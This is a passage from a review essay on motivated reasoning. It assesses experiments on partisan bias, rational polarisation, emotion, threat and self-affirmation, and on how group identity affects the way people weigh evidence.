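Across the 24 issues and 48 arguments, participants moved towards the argument by similar amounts whether or not they had just learned that their leader opposed it. The leader's position also changed opinions, often by more than the argument did. People seemed to add the two together, as separate pieces of evidence. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data and got the same results, which also held up under several further checks.

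These results count against Kahan's model of identity protection. Trump's and Biden's positions changed people's opinions, so they must have been new to many participants. This undercuts the defence that participants already knew the positions and that loyalty therefore affected everyone equally.

The experiment provides less evidence about why people followed their leader. *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), the university's announcement of the study, says that leaders' positions are influential because they contain useful information, not because of blind loyalty. The data do not establish this, because a voter could weigh the argument fairly and also move towards Trump's position to stay in line with other Trump voters. The announcement acknowledges that participants saw the leaders' positions without the justifications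 that partisan media usually supply, and that other arguments might have produced different results.

### When closer scrutiny is reasonable

Coppock and Tappin's experiments suggest that people are less biased than many psychologists thought. Several philosophers and cognitive scientists argue that some behaviour that looks biased is reasonable. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends examining unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence.

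Kelly considers people who disagree about whether the death penalty deters murder and who read one study on each side. A believer in deterrence skims the study that supports it, examines the other closely, and notices that the states in that second study differed in ways that could explain its result. A result supports a conclusion less strongly when something else could explain it, so the believer now has a good reason to give that study less weight. Ignoring the alternative explanation would be unreasonable, however the believer found it. An opponent of the death penalty who examined the study supporting deterrence just as closely could reasonably move the other way.

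Kelly justifies spending more effort on the unwelcome study by comparing it to how scientists treat anomalies. Nobody has time to check everything, and a result that contradicts what a person has good reason to believe is more likely to contain a mistake.

Kelly's argument has two limits. First, it requires people's objections to be good, and counting hostile thoughts, as Taber and Lodge did, cannot show whether they were. Second, people who know they examined only one side closely should allow for the flaws they would probably have found on the other. Kelly accepts that this knowledge is itself evidence, so his argument defends people better if they do not notice how unevenly they search.

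### How the same evidence can divide reasonable people

Jern, Chang and Kemp consider two people who have looked equally hard at the same evidence. If the two agree on how probable the evidence is when a claim is true and when it is false, then under Bayes' rule they revise their belief in the claim in the same direction. Jern and colleagues show that they can revise it in opposite directions when the evidence also depends on something else about which they disagree.

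Suppose the other matter is whether the expert body is independent or works for an interest group. The doubter and the believer disagree only about which kind of body this is. They agree that an independent body would affirm the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, and that a body working for the interest group would affirm it with probability 0.5 if true and 0.8 if false.

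| | Doubter | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the body is independent | 10% | 90% |
| Probability of affirming a true claim | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Probability of affirming a false claim | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.74 | 5.06 |
| Belief in the claim, before and after | 20% → 16% | 60% → 88% |

The second and third rows are averages over the two kinds of body. One statement moves the two people's beliefs apart, although both follow Bayes' rule and neither wants the claim to be true or false. The doubter's estimate of the chance that the body is independent also falls to 4%.

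Jern and colleagues show that polarisation can be rational, but not that it usually is. Their model applies to a real dispute only if people held the relevant background beliefs beforehand, and few experiments have measured those beliefs. The model cannot explain predictable polarisation, which standard Bayesian assumptions rule out.

Dorst tries to explain the predictable kind using ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that a rational person can be unsure how to respond to. In his example, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and then briefly shows some letters with gaps, such as P?AN?T. The letters can be completed to form a word (here, "planet") if the coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. Someone who finds a word knows that the coin landed heads, while someone who finds nothing cannot be sure whether there is no word or they have missed it.

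Suppose people find the word half the time when there is one. They find a word in a quarter of all rounds and become certain of heads. In the other three quarters, their confidence in heads should fall to 33% by the standard calculation, which makes the average over all rounds 50%. Dorst argues that people who find nothing may also have a faint sense that a word is there, without being able to tell how far to trust it. If their confidence therefore falls only to 40%, the average is 55%. For people who play with the rule reversed, so that a word means tails, average confidence in heads is 45%. The two groups predictably diverge about a fair coin, yet everyone's beliefs are more accurate on average than if they had never looked at the letters. The groups also diverged when Dorst ran a version of the task online.

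Looking for a flaw in a study is similar. A flaw is clear once found, but someone who finds none can't be sure whether the study is good or they missed something. People who mostly examine unwelcome studies therefore tend to grow more confident in what they already believed. Dorst adds that they have an honest reason to examine those studies, because they expect to find more flaws in them.

The argument depends on whether 40% is a reasonable response or a mistake. On the standard view, a rational person always knows how strongly their evidence supports a claim, so anyone who stops at 40% has miscalculated. Dorst considers this unrealistic for people with limited insight into their own minds. His objection is plausible, but uncertainty about the right answer does not by itself explain why people should err towards finding a word. The drift also depends on how people search, so a directional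 goal that made them search unwelcome studies harder would produce the same drift.

### Sensible trust in a polluted environment

Most people don't read studies, so what they believe about the climate or vaccines depends mostly on whom they trust. The philosopher Neil Levy (2021), in *Bad Beliefs*, argues that people who reject the scientific consensus often defer to others in much the same way as people who accept it. Like Hardwig, Levy begins from the fact that nobody can check most of what they believe. A sensible person therefore relies on signs of reliability, such as qualifications, agreement among experts and shared values. Williams explains that people who share your values have less reason to deceive you.

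These signs can mislead. An industry can fund an institute that looks like a university department, journals can publish almost anything for a fee, and broadcasters can give a lone dissenter as much time as the rest of a field. Levy calls this epistemic pollution. Even someone who sensibly relies on the usual signs will then pick up false beliefs. Levy concludes that cleaning up this pollution would do more good than teaching individuals to think critically.

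Shared values are a better sign of honesty than of knowledge. A neighbour who votes the same way may have no reason to lie about the climate and still know nothing about it. Levy's argument is therefore stronger when people suspect experts of deceiving them than when they believe the experts are honest but still prefer a less informed source.

### Whether people trust whoever suits their group

Trust may itself result from group loyalty. If a conservative distrusts climate scientists because other conservatives do, and would lose friends by trusting them, then a directional goal (the wish to reach a particular conclusion) still affects that person's beliefs, by first affecting whom they trust. The psychologist Keith Stanovich suggests something similar about the prior beliefs that people bring to experiments. Williams replies that this may be true, but that the experiments cannot support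 it because they do not show where those beliefs came from.

Trust can also come to match a group's beliefs without any such goal. Suppose a person gives a new source a 50% chance of being sound, in the same sense as the studies above. The source then takes a position on three unrelated claims that the person considers 20% likely each. If it denies all three, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is sound to 76%. If it affirms all three, the chance falls to 12%. People who grow up among a group's beliefs therefore tend to trust the group's sources, because those sources seem to them to be right more often. In the United States, a person's view on abortion helps predict their view on climate change, though neither view supports the other. This kind of trust may explain the link, because the person may have learned both views from the same people.

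Some of the evidence Williams cites is harder to explain this way. In one set of experiments, people's beliefs about whether climate change is real depended on whether the proposed solution suited their party's policies. A defender of the trust view could say that the solution hints at who is behind the science and what they want. That is possible, but people would have to make a fairly elaborate inference about a source, when simple dislike of the solution would explain the result.

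Party supporters also follow the news more closely when it is good for their party. The trust view does little to explain this, since a newspaper is no less reliable when it reports bad news. A wish to avoid unpleasant information explains it easily. But this evidence is about what people choose to read, whereas Coppock and Tappin showed people arguments they might never have looked for. The case against directional goals is therefore stronger for how people weigh an argument they have read than for whether they read it.

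## The view that emotion decides whether evidence is taken in

Party supporters who stop following the news when it turns bad are avoiding an unpleasant feeling. Feelings may also affect how people treat the evidence they do read. If so, an angry or frightened person may reject a statement they would accept when calm, even though their group, prior beliefs and trust in the source have not changed. To test this, researchers have to specify which feeling they mean, because "emotion" covers several different things.

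A mother reading a leaflet about a vaccine may have four kinds of feeling. She may have been irritable since breakfast, a mood unrelated to the leaflet. The leaflet's tone may anger her, which is a reaction to the message. The word "vaccine" may have made her uneasy for years, which is a feeling about the topic. Finally, one of the figures may provoke surprise, confusion or curiosity, which psychologists call epistemic emotions because they concern what a person knows or fails to understand.

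These differences affect what a correlation can show. The leaflet cannot have caused her morning irritability, so if irritable people believe leaflets less, their mood may be part of the reason. But if people who get angry at the leaflet believe it less, the anger may have caused the disbelief, or they may be angry because they have already decided it is wrong.

### Competing theories

Taber and Lodge think that feelings arise before reasoning and steer it. Someone who has thought a lot about gun control already has good or bad feelings about it. Reading about the topic revives those feelings, which then influence which thoughts come to mind. *Emotions, Partisanship, and Misperceptions* (Weeks, 2015) quotes their description of "automatic affective processes that establish the direction and strength of biases". The students in their experiments attacked unwelcome arguments, but the experiments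 timed the students' reading and counted their objections, so they provide only indirect evidence about what the students felt.

The political scientist George Marcus and his colleagues think that different unpleasant feelings have different effects. In their theory of affective intelligence, people rely on habits, such as supporting their usual party, until something new and uncertain makes them anxious. Anxiety then leads them to look for information and consider options they would normally ignore. Anger, which people feel when someone blocks or wrongs them, makes them more certain and so strengthens their habits. In some early evidence for the theory, voters who felt anxious about their own party's candidate were more likely to reconsider their vote. But these voters may have been anxious because they had already learned something bad about the candidate.

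Many philosophers hold that an emotion can be a response to reasons. Fear fits danger and anger fits wrongdoing, so both can be well or badly founded, as beliefs can. *Emotions and Policy Views* (Algan, Davoine and colleagues, 2025) traces to Spinoza the idea that emotions complement reasoning instead of opposing it. Schaefer, in *Hiding in Horror*, an essay on climate science, similarly argues that we cannot understand why people believe something without considering the desire, fear or sorrow that surrounds it. Someone who is angry that a company hid the results of a safety test, for example, also has good reason to treat its next safety statement as weaker evidence. But anger can outlast its reasons or spread to companies that did nothing wrong, and irritation from something unrelated, such as a traffic jam, is no reason to doubt anyone.

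If feeling comes first, people should react to an unwelcome sentence before they have time to think about it. Abendroth, Nauroth and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Non-strategic detection of identity-threatening information*. In their study, 77 psychology students read sentences about psychologists one word at a time, at 300 milliseconds per word. The word "True" or "False" then appeared, and the students pressed the matching key, whatever they thought of the sentence. They were slower to press "True" after false sentences, apparently because they had already noticed the falsehood. They were also slower to press it after insulting sentences, such as "Psychologists are very unpopular", although other students had judged these about as likely to be true as the flattering ones.

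The delay suggests that people notice a threat quickly and without trying to. However, students who identified more strongly with their field did not show a larger delay, which is surprising if the reaction protects an identity. Abendroth and colleagues did not measure emotion. A student who hesitates before pressing a key may also still accept the sentence after thinking about it.

### Anger, anxiety and false political claims

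An experimenter has to assign an emotion to find out what it causes. Weeks did this in spring 2014 by having 768 American adults write for at least two minutes. Some wrote about what angered them about immigration or the death penalty, others about what made them anxious about it, and a control group about something relaxing. Everyone then read a news article containing four false claims, such as that immigrants are more likely than native-born citizens to become criminals.

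Weeks also randomly varied whether the article attributed the claims to Republicans or Democrats in Congress, and whether a fact-checking organisation rebutted them. Participants then rated how true they thought each claim was, and Weeks scored their accuracy from 1 to 5. The table shows the comparisons that tested the predictions. They come from two statistical models, so the relaxed group has slightly different scores in the last two rows.

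| Source of the false claims | Correction | Relaxed group | Emotional group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party | No | 2.83 | 2.45 (angry) |
| Other party | No | 2.94 | 2.52 (anxious) |
| Own party | Yes | 3.46 | 3.41 (angry) |
| Own party | Yes | 3.52 | 3.29 (anxious) |

Without a correction, angry people were more likely to believe their own party's false claims, and anxious people were more likely to believe the other party's. Both differences were about 0.4 points and unlikely to be due to chance. They fit Marcus's theory, but they also show that the open-mindedness anxiety produces extends to false claims.

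Corrections improved accuracy by about 0.8 points on average, twice the effect of either emotion, and they helped whatever the emotion and whichever party had made the claims. Weeks had expected angry people to resist corrections of their own party's claims and anxious people to benefit from them most, but found neither. Angry people who read their own party's claims scored 0.96 points higher with a correction than without one, compared with 0.63 points for relaxed people. The correction therefore removed almost all of the difference anger had made.

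These results are good evidence that anger doesn't stop people from taking in a clear correction, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference. The gap between angry and relaxed people after a correction had a margin of error of almost 0.4 points, which is as large as the effect of anger when there was no correction. The emotions were also mild. On a scale from 1 to 5, the angry group reported an average anger of 2.1, compared with 1.4 in the relaxed group, and the difference in anxiety was smaller. Weeks adds that the claims probably mattered little to anyone's party identity, so people could give them up without thinking less of their party.

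The writing task may also have changed more than people's feelings. Someone who spends two minutes describing what angers them about immigration also recalls complaints about it, which could make a false claim seem more plausible. Tappin and colleagues raised a similar problem with experiments on motives, in which changing the motive usually changes something else too.

### Feelings that the evidence provokes

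Outside experiments like this one, the evidence itself often provokes the emotion. *Feeling Our Way Through Misperceptions* reports two experiments on corrections about the human causes of climate change, with 3,610 participants in the United States and Britain. The corrections made people angrier, more frustrated and more anxious, and less happy and enthusiastic. Only anxiety and empathy predicted a greater willingness to revise a misperception. It made no difference whether the correction came from experts or from an assembly of citizens.

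The researchers assigned the corrections but did not control how people felt, so the experiments show that corrections upset people, but not that anxiety makes people more willing to change their minds. People may have become anxious because they took the correction seriously. Those who said they were willing to revise a belief also may not have gone on to revise it.

Climate information does not always provoke a noticeable emotional reaction. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,000 Americans who were sceptical about climate change and randomly assigned two thirds to read a news article about it and the rest to read one about something else. The climate articles raised concern by just over 0.2 standard deviations, a modest shift relative to the differences between participants, and had no clear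 effect on their emotions overall. Only strong sceptics reported mildly negative feelings. But participants rated their feelings after answering twelve questions about climate change and making a decision about a donation, so a brief reaction could have faded.

People who react angrily may have good reason to. Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, surveyed 422 people in Austria in December 2021. They asked participants how they had felt over the past few days, then showed them twelve true and twelve false news items about COVID-19. An earlier American study by Martel and colleagues had found that people who reported stronger emotions beforehand were more likely to believe false political news. The Austrian study found no link between prior mood and the ability to tell true news from false.

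However, participants were angrier at the false items than at the true ones, often because they had recognised that the items were false. In these cases, the anger followed from a correct judgment, as the philosophers' account allows. A researcher who recorded only the anger might have concluded that the false news was manipulating participants. Participants with different prior beliefs became angry for different reasons. The sample was educated and mostly left-leaning, and on average it rated the false items only 23% accurate, so a group with more vaccine sceptics might have been angrier at the true items.

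Algan and colleagues found that a message meant to anger people can also make them more likely to accept a scientific claim. They randomly assigned Americans to watch different videos about wildfires in California. One, meant to cause fear, showed people trapped by the fire. Another, meant to cause anger, also blamed an electricity company for neglecting its equipment and the government for failing to hold it to account. The anger video strengthened belief in human-caused climate change and support for climate policies, while the fear video had no significant effect.

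If fear always made people more open to evidence and anger always made them less open, the result would have been the reverse. But the angering video also gave viewers information about who was responsible, which may have changed beliefs even in viewers who felt no anger. The random assignment shows only that the video as a whole changed beliefs.

Most research on epistemic emotions concerns learning. Jheng, Catrysse and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts through a fine-grained measure*, studied texts that state a common misconception and then correct it. Readers learned more from these texts than from texts that did not refute the misconception. The paragraphs that presented the misconception with its correction made readers more curious and confused, or less bored. But readers who felt negative epistemic emotions at the sentence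 giving the correct answer were less likely to revise their beliefs.

Confusion may therefore be useful when it shows that a reader has noticed a conflict, but a bad sign if it remains after the reader gets the answer. Jheng and colleagues did not assign readers to have these feelings either. A reader who cannot follow an explanation will probably feel frustrated and learn little, even if the frustration has no effect on learning.

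### Threat

Several theories hold that people resist evidence when it threatens them. Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2025), in *When the Shot Backfires*, illustrate this with people who play violent video games and read that such games increase aggression. If the players suspect that someone wants to restrict their games, they may feel reactance, an urge to restore a freedom that seems at risk. Reactance usually involves anger and counterarguments. The players may also feel cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, because they believe from their own experience that the games are harmless. The research may also threaten their view of themselves, if it suggests that they are bad people, or their group identity, if it suggests that gamers in general are.

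In two experiments with 1,576 people, Seetahul and Greitemeyer randomly assigned some participants to read summaries of research that found violent video games increase aggression. People who rarely played such games moved towards this conclusion, while the heaviest players moved away from it. Seetahul and Greitemeyer attribute the difference to heavy players feeling threatened, but they inferred this from how much people played. Heavy players also have more experience of the games and may have read criticism of the research, which could explain the difference.

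People may also feel threatened when they learn that most others disagree with them. Renström, Bäck and Remsö (2026), in *When Being in the Minority Feels Threatening*, ran two experiments with 376 and 698 people in Sweden. Some saw an invented social media post reporting, for example, that more Swedes had become positive about vaccines. Others saw a post about an unrelated subject, such as exercise. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how close they felt to "the group of vaccine-hesitant individuals".

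In both experiments, the vaccine post provoked more negative emotion in people who felt very close to this group, and people who felt more negative emotion had stronger anti-vaccine attitudes. Renström and colleagues conclude that hesitant people feel threatened when they learn they are in the minority, and so harden their views. But the post had no direct effect on attitudes in either experiment. The conclusion relies on the post's effect on emotion, which the experiments tested, and on the link between emotion and attitudes, which is only a correlation.

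Even if the emotion did change attitudes, the effect would be small. In the first experiment, the post raised negative emotion by about 0.8 points among people who felt closest to the group, and each point was associated with an increase of 0.12 in anti-vaccine attitudes. Multiplying the two gives an increase of about 0.1 on a seven-point scale. The same calculation for the second experiment gives about 0.16.

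Renström and colleagues acknowledge that the attitudes may have caused the emotions, since people who dislike vaccines will probably dislike hearing that vaccines are popular. Their measure of identity also correlated closely with anti-vaccine attitudes, at 0.59 in the first experiment and 0.69 in the second, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some participants may have said they felt close to vaccine-hesitant people simply because they agreed with them.

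Threat can also make people take in more bad news. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 19 people to expect to give a speech in front of judges soon, and 16 to expect to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Everyone then estimated their own risk of 40 misfortunes, such as burglary, saw the average risk for similar people, and later estimated their own risk again. The news was bad if the average was higher than a person's first estimate, such as 30% for burglary after a guess of 20%, and good if it was lower.

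The researchers measured how closely each person's revisions matched the size of their original errors. People who expected to write an essay responded more to good news than to bad. People who expected to give a speech responded about equally to both, because they had become more responsive to bad news. The researchers found a similar pattern in 28 firefighters on duty, where more anxious firefighters responded more to bad news, but they only measured the firefighters' anxiety and did not induce it.

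These samples are very small, and other researchers have argued that the usual preference for good news does not exist. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, reply that the methods behind this criticism are flawed. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* reports that the preference faded during the pandemic, this time because people responded less to good news, and later returned. Threat may therefore reduce optimism without making people learn more from warnings. The researchers could not randomly assign exposure to the pandemic, and much else changed at the same time.

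The idea that threat causes resistance may be compatible with Garrett's results, because the threats were of different kinds. In Garrett's study, the threat was having to give a speech, which people could not avoid by doubting a statistic about burglary. Gamers who doubt a study of violent games do remove the threat, because it comes from the study. This difference could explain why people become more cautious when a threat comes from elsewhere and more defensive when it comes from the evidence. An experiment that included both kinds of threat could test this.

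### Reducing threat through self-affirmation

If threat causes resistance, reducing the threat should make people more open to evidence. One way to reduce it comes from self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988. Steele argued that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, so a reminder of their worth in one part of life should make a threat in another easier to bear. In the usual exercise, people write about a value that matters to them, such as family or friendship, and describe a time when they lived up to it. Cohen (2007) proposed that the exercise would make people more open to information that conflicts with an identity they are thinking about at the time.

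Some early results were promising. *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* describes an experiment in which people who completed a self-affirmation exercise were less likely to post negative comments about research that threatened their group. This effect did not depend on how strongly they identified with the group. But most early political studies were small, and many found benefits only in particular subgroups, which differed between studies.

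Eight research teams later combined eleven published and unpublished experiments on political topics, the largest with 3,799 participants. The experiments measured factual beliefs, conspiracy beliefs, trust in news sources and hostility towards the other party. The teams looked for a benefit among the people who should have felt most threatened, such as strong party supporters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average extra effect for these people was 0.00, with a margin of error of about 0.01.

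Self-affirmation has also failed to increase support for vaccination. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* reports that parents with negative attitudes to vaccines were less willing to vaccinate after the exercise (average score 3.06) than without it (3.78). The exercise did not affect parents with positive attitudes. This apparent harm is uncertain because the difference in the exercise's effect on the two groups could have been due to chance. Another analysis of the same experiment found no sign that the effect depended on parents' initial attitudes, although an earlier experiment by the same researchers had found that it did.

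These failures are strong evidence against using self-affirmation to make people accept political facts. They are weaker evidence on whether threat causes resistance, because the exercise may not have made anyone feel less threatened. Researchers rarely check whether it did, partly because asking people how they feel about themselves could change the result.

### How to test whether emotion causes resistance

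A convincing experiment would induce different emotions using material that has no bearing on the evidence. The experimenter could use short films to make some participants angry, some anxious and some calm, then give them all the same expert statement about an unrelated topic. Algan and colleagues tried to separate emotion from policy content by showing a wildfire video before asking about trade and immigration. But the video blamed corrupt officials and greedy companies, which could affect viewers' opinions of many policies.

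The experimenter also needs to check that the films produced the intended emotions. *Age, Anger, and Gratitude* reports an online experiment in which the procedure failed to produce anger or gratitude. If the researchers had not measured these emotions, they might have concluded that anger has no effect on whether people take advice.

Each emotional group should include people who receive welcome evidence and people who receive unwelcome evidence of equal strength, and the experimenter should measure beliefs before and after. Suppose calm doubters move from 20% to 53% after an expert statement, as in the earlier example, while angry doubters move only to 33%. The angry doubters are treating the evidence as if its likelihood ratio were 2 instead of 4.5. If angry people respond as much as calm people to welcome evidence, anger has made them resist unwelcome evidence in particular. If they respond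 less to both kinds, anger may simply have distracted them. Weeks came close to this design by assigning the emotion, the party and the correction, but measured beliefs only afterwards.

Anger provoked by the evidence itself is harder to study, because experimenters cannot assign it without changing the evidence. They could instead have all participants read the same statement and then try to reduce the anger, for example by giving a random half a calming exercise before asking everyone what they believe. The other half would need a pause of the same length, because extra time to think could also change people's minds.

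## Does group identity alone change what people accept?

Most evidence for motivated reasoning can be explained equally well by distrust of the source, as Druckman and McGrath argue. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs two groups that differ in which answer they want and in nothing else that bears on the answer.

To test whether group identity alone changes what people accept, an experimenter should compare groups that are equally well informed about the subject. Otherwise, the better informed group will judge differently for good reasons. The groups should also trust the source equally, which the experimenter can arrange by leaving it unnamed or by showing both groups the same record of its successes and mistakes. Both should see equally strong evidence. Democrats and Republicans in an ordinary survey rarely meet any of these conditions.

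The Cultural Cognition Project points out that a new issue, on which nobody has a meaningful prior belief, is a good test of whether people are protecting their group or merely favouring what they already believe. If they are protecting their group, they should still divide on the issue once they know which answer suits it.

### Assigning people to teams at random

Researchers can meet these conditions by creating the groups from scratch. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) did this in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, in two experiments with 1,411 American adults recruited through the research platform Prolific. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes, participants took a personality test that supposedly determined whether they belonged to Team Spain or Team Greece. The researchers actually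 assigned the teams at random and left some people without one.

Participants then judged statements as true or false. Some flattered Spain, such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece", and others flattered Greece. Someone who knew a lot about Spain was equally likely to be on either team, so on average the teams should have known the same amount. They should also have had the same opinions of the two countries and the researchers before the test.

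People accepted statements that flattered their own team more readily than ones that flattered the other team, even though the teams did not differ in prior knowledge. To show this, the researchers had to distinguish how readily people answer "true" from how well they can tell true statements from false ones.

### Separating knowledge from readiness to believe

They used signal detection theory, which Batailler, Brannon and colleagues also apply to news in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*. In this theory, a person finds each statement more or less plausible and answers "true" when that plausibility exceeds a threshold.

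Suppose false statements have an average plausibility of 0 and true ones an average of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages measures the person's ability to tell true from false, which researchers call truth sensitivity. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when the distance or the threshold changes.

| Case | Distance | Threshold | True statements accepted | False statements accepted |
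|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person without a team | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Statements flatter own team | 1 | 0.25 | 77% | 40% |
| Statements flatter other team | 1 | 0.75 | 60% | 23% |
| Person who knows more | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |

In the experiments, team membership changed people's threshold for accepting a statement. A lower threshold makes a person accept more statements, both true and false, whereas greater knowledge makes them accept more true statements and fewer false ones.

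*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this shift from a person's overall threshold for calling statements true. A gullible person has a low threshold for every statement, whereas a biased person may be quite sceptical overall but has a lower threshold for welcome statements than for unwelcome ones.

Knowledge could still explain an apparent difference in thresholds. Suppose a Republican has spent years hearing claims that favour Republicans, some true and some false. All such claims now sound familiar, which raises the plausibility of each by 0.25. If the threshold stays at 0.5, this person accepts 77% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones, the same percentages as if the threshold had fallen to 0.25. We therefore cannot tell from the answers alone whether the claims became more plausible or the person became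 less demanding, so experiments with real party supporters could not settle the question. This problem does not arise with people who joined Team Spain a few minutes earlier, because they had not spent years hearing its side.

Random assignment shows that belonging to a team caused the shift, but it shows less clearly that a wish to believe did. Someone who has just been told that their personality suits Spain may start thinking about Spanish painters and explorers, which may make flattering claims about Spain seem more plausible. This is close to Kunda's suggestion that a wish works by determining which question people ask. Some participants may also have answered "true" to support their team without believing the statement.

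It is hard to say whether real parties would have a larger or smaller effect. Most Americans probably have to guess how many Nobel Prizes Spain has won, and a team may sway a guess more easily than it sways someone who knows the answer. But a party that someone has supported for decades could have a much stronger influence than a label from a sham test, since people don't risk losing friends over Team Spain.

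Researchers cannot assign people to real groups, but they can remind people of the groups they already belong to. *'Us versus Them'*, an article from the Frankfurt School, a business school in Germany, describes a study that did this by changing only the order of the questions. Some participants answered questions about a "threatening" social group before giving their views on various topics, and others gave their views first. Depending on the topic, disagreement between groups was 8% to 35% greater among those asked about the threatening group first, so a 20-point gap would grow to between about 22 and 27 points. The difference also appeared on factual questions.

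Neither set of participants received new information, so differences in evidence cannot explain the result. But the reminder may have changed what people were willing to say more than what they believed. Thinking about a threatening group may also have made some of them anxious or angry.

### Messages that carry no information

Real party supporters have prior beliefs that an experimenter cannot remove. In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), the economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment in which those beliefs should make no difference. He asked Americans questions with numerical answers, nine of them on political topics. One question stated that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the figure in 2016, which was 53.

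Participants answered a question with a number they considered equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the correct answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came at random from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants did not know which source had sent it and had to estimate the probability that it was True News.

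Suppose a Republican guesses 60 and believes the answer is equally likely to be above or below that. True News would send "greater" if the answer were above 60, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 60. Each case has a probability of 0.5, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and for this person the message is no evidence of which source sent it. The same is true for a Democrat who guesses 45, although the two disagree considerably about crime. Each person's guess already reflects their prior belief, and the message only compares the answer with that guess.

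Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 and analysed the answers of 987 people who passed attention checks. On the political topics, people rated a message 9.1 percentage points more likely to be from True News when it favoured their party than when it favoured the other party. The standard error was 0.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The effect appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger among stronger party supporters. People trusted favourable messages about 4 points more, and unfavourable ones about 5 points less, than messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. A second experiment a year later confirmed the findings.

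People also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on the political topics, partly because their guesses tended to be wrong in the direction that suited their party. If a Republican overestimates the murder rate, the true message is that the answer is lower, which is unwelcome, and the false message is that it is even higher, which is welcome. But a gap of about 3 points remained after Thaler accounted for which party each message favoured. Thaler argues that this is because people's errors also reflect what they want to believe, which their party does not fully reveal.

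Half of the participants could revise their guess after the message. They followed messages that favoured their party more often than other messages. They were also more likely to move away from the average guess than towards it, so their beliefs polarised even though the messages contained no information.

This is some of the best evidence that motives affect how people weigh evidence, because it rules out most explanations based on prior belief. It also suggests that participants were not only showing support for their party. If they had been, their first guesses would already have reflected that support, and they would have had no reason to move further in the same direction after a message.

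It is harder to exclude the alternative explanation that people's first guesses leaned slightly against their own party, because they answered quickly and became more partisan when they thought again. Suppose our Republican guesses 60 but, on reflection, thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the answer is higher. By Bayes' rule, they should then consider "greater" 54.5% likely to be true and "less" 45.5% likely, a difference of 9 points, which is as large as the whole effect.

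Thaler acknowledges this possibility but doubts it, partly because people spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds). That is weak evidence about what they were thinking. A better reason for doubt is that the errors would have to disfavor each person's own party on many different topics, even though Thaler rewarded accurate first guesses.

### Judging a study before seeing its results

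Thaler's messages were much simpler than most scientific evidence. In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) ran four experiments with 4,010 participants to test how people judge research. Some participants rated a study's methods before learning its results, and others rated the same methods afterwards. The first group could not adjust their ratings to suit the results, so these "blinded" ratings served as a standard for the others. Scientific journals sometimes use the same safeguard by agreeing to publish a study before anyone knows its results.

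Celniker's dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022), describes an experiment in which 466 people read about a study of the death penalty. The study compared ten pairs of neighbouring American states, each pair made up of one state with the death penalty and one without. In eight pairs, the state with the death penalty had the lower murder rate. Participants rated specific features of the study from 1 to 7, such as whether ten pairs were enough.

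Without knowing the results, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated the research methods about equally. Opponents who knew the results rated the methods 0.93 points lower than opponents who did not. Supporters who knew the results rated the methods 0.16 points higher than supporters who did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the bias therefore came from people marking down unwelcome research.

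The effect was weaker in another experiment, in which 463 people rated the methods of a study. The study had found that trigger warnings, which alert readers to distressing content, did not reduce anxiety. Among people who supported these warnings, those who knew the result rated the methods about 0.3 points lower than those who did not, but the difference was uncertain.

Once they had learned the study's results, opponents of the death penalty also rated its credibility 0.4 points higher if they had judged the methods blind. They may have judged the results more fairly because they had examined the methods first, or they may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier ratings.

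Whether the lower ratings are unreasonable depends on what people were rating. As the earlier example of the sound and unsound studies showed, someone can reasonably think that an unexpected result is more likely to come from a flawed study. Celniker replies that particular features do not depend on the result, since ten pairs of states are either enough or too few whatever the murder rates turn out to be. This is convincing for a question about sample size, but participants' ratings of different features were closely related. That suggests many of them gave their overall impression of the study each time, so a reasonable doubt about the study could have affected all their ratings.

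Celniker and Ditto also tried to separate what people wanted from what they expected. In the death-penalty experiment, for example, they asked participants whether they supported the policy and whether they thought it deterred crime. *Of preferences and priors* reports that, across the four experiments, preferences and prior beliefs each biased the ratings independently.

The individual experiments were less consistent. Expectations clearly predicted ratings of the death-penalty study after Celniker accounted for support, but support did not clearly predict them after he accounted for expectations. For trigger warnings, the reverse was true. Support and expectations were also closely correlated (0.72 and 0.62), so a person's support for a policy may reflect expectations about its effects that a single question did not capture. Both experiments compared people with different opinions rather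 than people from different groups, so they are weaker evidence about group identity than Hubeny's.

### Paying for correct answers

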